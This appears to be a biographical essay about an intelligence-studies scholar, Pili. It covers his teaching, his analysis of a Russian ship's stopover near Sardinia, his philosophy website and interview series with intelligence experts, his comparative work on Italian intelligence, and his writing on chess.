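Pili's staff profile lists one course, IA 261, Hypothesis Testing. James Madison University's course catalogue, *Intelligence Analysis (IA)*, describes it as a comparison of rival theories by "their explanatory power and predictive success". Students learn to fit facts into a theory, assess that theory, and qualify or revise it under uncertainty. The course comes early in the degree and leads to others on causes, counterfactuals and strategy.

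One of Pili's recent articles could serve as an exercise for it. In February 2026 the Sparta IV left its usual route and spent several days off the east coast of Sardinia, near Italian military bases. In *The Mysterious Stopover of Sparta IV Near Sardinia*, Pili and Boerstling (2026) doubt that the ship was sheltering from bad weather, because the waves were only about 2.5 metres high and it could have found easier waters further from NATO patrols. They suggest its crew may have been studying how Italy would respond, waiting for other ships, or dealing with a malfunction. They favour a limited monitoring operation but leave the other explanations open.

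The ship's track may help a little more than they allow. The ship circled at a steady 10 to 11 knots, and its top speed is about 14, so a serious engine failure seems unlikely. But the track would look much the same whether the ship was waiting or watching.

Pili involves undergraduates in his research, and their projects usually begin with a need in the analytic community or a question from the media. Two students noticed changes in Chinese military exercises in the Taiwan Strait. Three others combined satellite maps, economic forecasts and a study of infrastructure to ask how Russia and China might adjust as Arctic ice retreats and trade routes open. Another group studied how Iranian drones had changed the fighting in Ukraine. Pili may set the first question, but he expects students to find the next ones themselves. The data are often messy, and he regards this as part of the training.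 He told James Madison University that students are "learning to deal with ambiguity" and to "make sense of partial information," which he said is what intelligence work really is.

In 2025 RUSI published *Russia's God of War*, an article on Russian artillery that he wrote with the students Brett Evans and Ryder Finn. It is more military history than open-source investigation. They follow Russian artillery from the First World War to Chechnya and argue that its psychological effect is a deliberate part of Russian strategy and that its use signals political resolve. Their best evidence is from 1916, when General Brusilov ordered barrages so long that the Austrians could no longer tell when an attack was coming.

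Other cases are less clear. In Grozny in 1995, the guns of Russian armoured vehicles could not point high enough to hit Chechen teams on the upper floors, so the army called in artillery to flatten the buildings. A student who had taken IA 261 might object that this explains the destruction without assuming the army wanted to send a message.

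## What has he written and edited for Italian and international readers?

Pili wrote for the general public well before he worked on intelligence. In 2009 he founded Scuola Filosofica ("Philosophical School"), an Italian website on philosophy and culture, and he has since written more than 800 posts for it, roughly one a week over fifteen years. His subjects include happiness in Kant and Spinoza, four kinds of time, and whether reason alone can prove that God exists. He also reviews books and announces his own academic articles on the site.

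Some of the posts would be hard to publish in a philosophy journal. In an essay on rational mysticism, he defends a theory of eternal truths and admits that it offends the tastes of analytic philosophers. As founder and editor, he could publish such essays without a referee, so they are a good guide to what he thinks but carry less weight than his journal articles.

In September 2019 the site celebrated its tenth anniversary with a one-day festival in Cagliari, Sardinia, with workshops for children, a chess tournament and three public discussions. Pili announced there that the site had reached a million readers in January. He was probably counting visits, since he later put its following at tens of thousands. By then he was turning to an international audience. He said in 2019 that, apart from a piece on Kant, he had published nothing in Italian for about a year, even on his own site.

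In about 2024, by his count fifteen years after the founding, Pili handed the editorship to Simone Di Massa, a young scholar of linguistics and literature in Milan who had worked with him for two years. He said that his other commitments left him too little time and that he thought it unhealthy for any institution to have the same person in charge for so long. He remains an author and supervisor, but Di Massa sets the agenda.

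### Intelligence & Interview

Scuola Filosofica's main contribution to intelligence studies is *Intelligence & Interview*, a series of interviews with scholars and former practitioners that started in June 2020. The site lists 35 of them, numbered 8 to 42 because Pili continued the count from seven older interviews on subjects such as medicine, publishing and the Templars.

Pili first considered a podcast but decided against it because conversation is hard to control, the series would have had to be in English, and some people in intelligence dislike that kind of public exposure. Instead he sent each guest written questions, usually ten, and asked them to approve the finished page before he promoted it. This gave guests who had worked for an agency time to ask permission for what they wrote. But nobody had to face an unwelcome follow-up question, so the interviews are better evidence of how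 specialists see their own work than of anything they would prefer to leave out.

Roman Kolodii, a Ukrainian researcher who studies Russian and Chinese cooperation in technology, joined as second interviewer in the second half of 2020. He brought in Ukrainian guests and more coverage of cyber security. On Pili's site, for example, Lennart Maschmeyer of ETH Zurich told Kolodii that his research shows close similarities between cyber operations, which people often see as new, and older subversive operations by intelligence agencies.

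The 2024 volume *Intelligence & Interviews* contains 28 interviews in Italian. The cover dates them all to 2020 and 2021, but the editors added a few later, including a second conversation with Svitlana Andrushchenko about doing research in Ukraine during the Russian invasion. Pili and Kolodii count 18 nationalities across the whole project and call their failure to find a Chinese expert a serious limitation. The book is narrower than that count suggests. For example, in the introduction they present interviews on Dutch and Brazilian intelligence that are not in the table of contents.

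For some passages, the translators started from machine output, revised it, and then asked the interviewees to approve the result. Pili and Kolodii insist that a human must take final responsibility and must know both the languages and the world of intelligence well enough to validate the machine's output. This requirement puts into practice Pili's 2021 argument about who checks the machine.

### Why the field stays divided

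In their introduction, Pili and Kolodii try to explain why researchers in different countries know so little of each other's work, starting with language. In their example, the police deal with a theft by an ordinary criminal, a specialised unit deals with one by a mafia member, and counter-intelligence deals with one by someone working for a secret service. Because a country's legal categories shape what its agencies do, a researcher has to read the laws and documents in the original language. In practice, the first people to study an agency are usually citizens of its own country.

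Each country also has its own history and its own idea of who threatens it. British scholars came to the subject through history and Americans through political science, both to explain their own countries' agencies. A general theory became necessary only when these perspectives met. The editors think intelligence studies is still more a postulate than an established discipline. They credit Jules Gaspard with the argument that these national differences count against a single definition of intelligence.

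The last part of their explanation concerns institutions. Associations for intelligence studies exist from Italy to Canada, but many of their members don't know about the other associations, and the editors know of no convention where these groups meet. They mention the International Association for Intelligence Education and the intelligence section of the International Studies Association as partial exceptions. The American scholar Stephen Marrin tried to build a common forum in that section.

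Language may matter less than the editors suggest. British and American scholars share a language but still began from different disciplines. Machine translation has also made foreign texts much easier to read, as the editors' own book shows. The theft example still holds, though, because even with a perfect translation, a reader needs to know which office handles which crime and why.

Pili and Kolodii also blame the agencies, which they think keep more secret than is reasonable. Conspiracy theories grow where information is scarce, vague or fragmentary, and no government can ask citizens to trust it without giving them reasons. The editors acknowledge that the distrust has real causes, such as the services' conduct during the Cold War and the torture of prisoners after 11 September 2001. They suggest that an expert could speak for the agencies in the media, much as defence ministries publish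 white papers. They also give the Italian authorities some credit for becoming more open since 2007.

Their American example weakens this argument. They write that such suspicions are probably weaker in the United States because its intelligence community is the most transparent, and that public trust follows from being publicly known. But they also write that American intelligence seems worse than other countries' services largely because people know more about it. If so, openness can reduce trust, at least when there are abuses to disclose. Conspiracy theories about the CIA have also persisted despite the release of many of its documents. Citizens may still have a right to the information, whether or not it reassures them.

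In one of the interviews, Philani Dhlamini, a risk analyst from Zimbabwe, warns that looking for common features in African intelligence can create a false uniformity, but he explains one that has a historical cause. In the former British colonies, intelligence grew out of bodies that protected colonial interests, including the police "special branches". The new states took these over at independence, and some of their agencies can still arrest people, which makes them resemble a secret police. A reader who knows only the British and American literature could easily mistake this power for a minor administrative detail. Agencies in West and Central Africa developed differently because France ran its colonies from Paris.

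Dhlamini also describes the Committee of Intelligence and Security Services of Africa, which brings together 51 agencies on a continent of 54 countries and must produce a joint intelligence estimate every year. European cooperation looks less ambitious. Pili interviewed two Belgian specialists, Robin Libert and Guy Rapaille. Rapaille told him that European services share a lot but that intelligence remains tied to national sovereignty, and he did not expect a European Union intelligence service within the next few years. The African committee gives its agencies the kind of regular meeting place that Pili and Kolodii would like scholars to have, though membership doesn't show how much the agencies tell each other.

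### Italy and the English-speaking world

Pili's work on Italian intelligence began with his book on war, *Filosofia pura della guerra*. During his doctorate he sent a copy to Mario Caligiuri at Calabria, and a long conversation followed. "Everything started with that," Pili writes. His account is better evidence for a link between his philosophy and his later career than the order of his publications. He says he joined Calabria's Intelligence Lab in 2018, but his older university profile gives 2017.

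In 2020 Pili and Caligiuri published *Intelligence Studies. Un'analisi comparata tra l'Italia e il mondo anglo-americano*, which compares the main themes, scholars and models of intelligence in Italy, the United States and Britain, covering both theory and practice. Caligiuri describes the English-speaking field as the most established, so the book was partly a way of introducing Italians to it.

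Italy's Department of Information for Security, which coordinates the country's secret services, listed the book as recommended reading. RUSI calls the list the department's "official digest", though its subtitle describes it as a bibliography "reasoned (but not too much)". The listing shows that officials thought the book useful to the public, but it doesn't replace a scholarly review.

The following year they presented the Italian side to foreign readers. Caligiuri and Pili (2021), in *Italian Intelligence Studies Literature*, sorted Italian writing on the subject into six categories:

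- history
- sources of intelligence
- international relations and geopolitics
- theories and theoretical frameworks
- great figures and memoirs
- law enforcement and the fight against organised crime

They then compared this literature with international intelligence studies by categories, topics, key questions and projects. They found that the Italian literature had grown since Italy reformed its intelligence services in 2007, and that Italian civil society increasingly recognised the importance of intelligence. The reform may have encouraged this growth, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The last category looks especially Italian, given Italy's long fight against the mafia, and it fits the editors' later example of the theft.

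The article filled a gap, because *Comparing National Approaches to the Study of Intelligence* (Van Puyvelde, Wirtz and colleagues, 2020) had covered France, Japan, Israel, Romania, Spain, Britain and the United States, but not Italy. That forum also shows that other scholars were already working across national borders, so the isolation that Pili and Kolodii describe is not complete.

Pili wrote about the 2007 reform with Fabrizio Minniti, an analyst who later helped to translate the interviews. In *What Happened?* (2020), they traced the roots of the Italian intelligence community and its development over roughly the previous decade. Before the reform, Italy had reorganised its services only once since 1945, in 1977. The 2007 law replaced the 1977 system and changed the rules on state secrets, among other things. According to *Culture of Security in Italy*, lawmakers also wanted to promote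 a "culture of security", both as a condition for the reform's success and as a new basis for relations between the services and citizens, but public debate and research were slow to develop. Pili's Italian publications are a small contribution to that debate, though he says the article with Minniti was meant to bring the Italian perspective to the international community.

He also reviews books for both audiences. For Italian readers, he reviewed *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Richard Heuer's 1999 book for the CIA, and called it a milestone. He reviewed Scuola Filosofica's *Sicurezza e Intelligence*, an Italian history of British intelligence, in English "for the international reader".

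RUSI credits Pili with seven books in Italian and fourteen peer-reviewed articles in intelligence studies, war studies, epistemology and cognitive psychology. The articles with Caligiuri and Minniti appeared in academic journals. The 2024 volume was reviewed differently. The editors checked the translations, the guests approved them, and the series publishes only books accepted by its scientific board. Virgilio Ilari, who directs the series, was also a guest on the website.

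Such overlaps are common in Pili's work. He sits on the editorial board of the Italian Society of Intelligence, which supported the interviews, and he interviewed Caligiuri and the society's secretary general. He is also a regional director of the International Association for Intelligence Education, according to the author's note in his article with Boerstling on the Sparta IV, and he interviewed its president. These ties are hard to avoid in a small field and probably helped him find guests, but they mean that much of the praise for the project, including Caligiuri's preface, comes from people who took part in it.

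### Chess

Pili is a keen chess player and wrote about the game before he wrote about war. An early book, *2001, Filosofia negli scacchi*, mixes chess with the history of philosophy. *Un mistero in bianco e nero* ("A Mystery in Black and White"), published in 2012, is a philosophical study of the game's form and foundations and its relation to knowledge and action. In it, Pili writes that the beauty of chess is for refined palates, although within everyone's reach, and compares it to beauty in mathematics and logic. In 2014 he published *Scacchi e guerra*, on chess and war.

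Pili also uses the 2012 book in his work on intelligence. In the introduction to the interviews, he and Kolodii cite it for the idea that a world champion does not improve the game alone, but relies on knowledge produced by thousands of unknown players. They think the same is true of intelligence history, where amateurs writing in their own languages do much of the work. The idea also resembles the case for democracy in Pili's doctoral thesis, which they cite alongside the book.

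He made the connection with analysts explicit in "Is a chess player an intelligence analyst?", published in 2019 in the *American Intelligence Journal*, a journal for professionals. Both chess players can see every piece, but the game is too complex to solve by calculation alone. Pili writes in his summary on Scuola Filosofica that players therefore have to judge an opponent's capabilities and intentions under pressure, much as analysts do, and that analysts can learn from how grandmasters and ordinary players examine a position.

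The comparison with chess works for the discipline of asking what the other side is threatening, but less well for evidence. A chess player may misunderstand a bishop, but her opponent cannot hide it or add a false one, whereas the Russian crews that Pili tracks do something like this with their ships' signals. She also knows that her opponent wants to win, and she chooses her own next move. An analyst may have to work out what the opponent wants and then persuade a minister, who has the right to ignore the advice.
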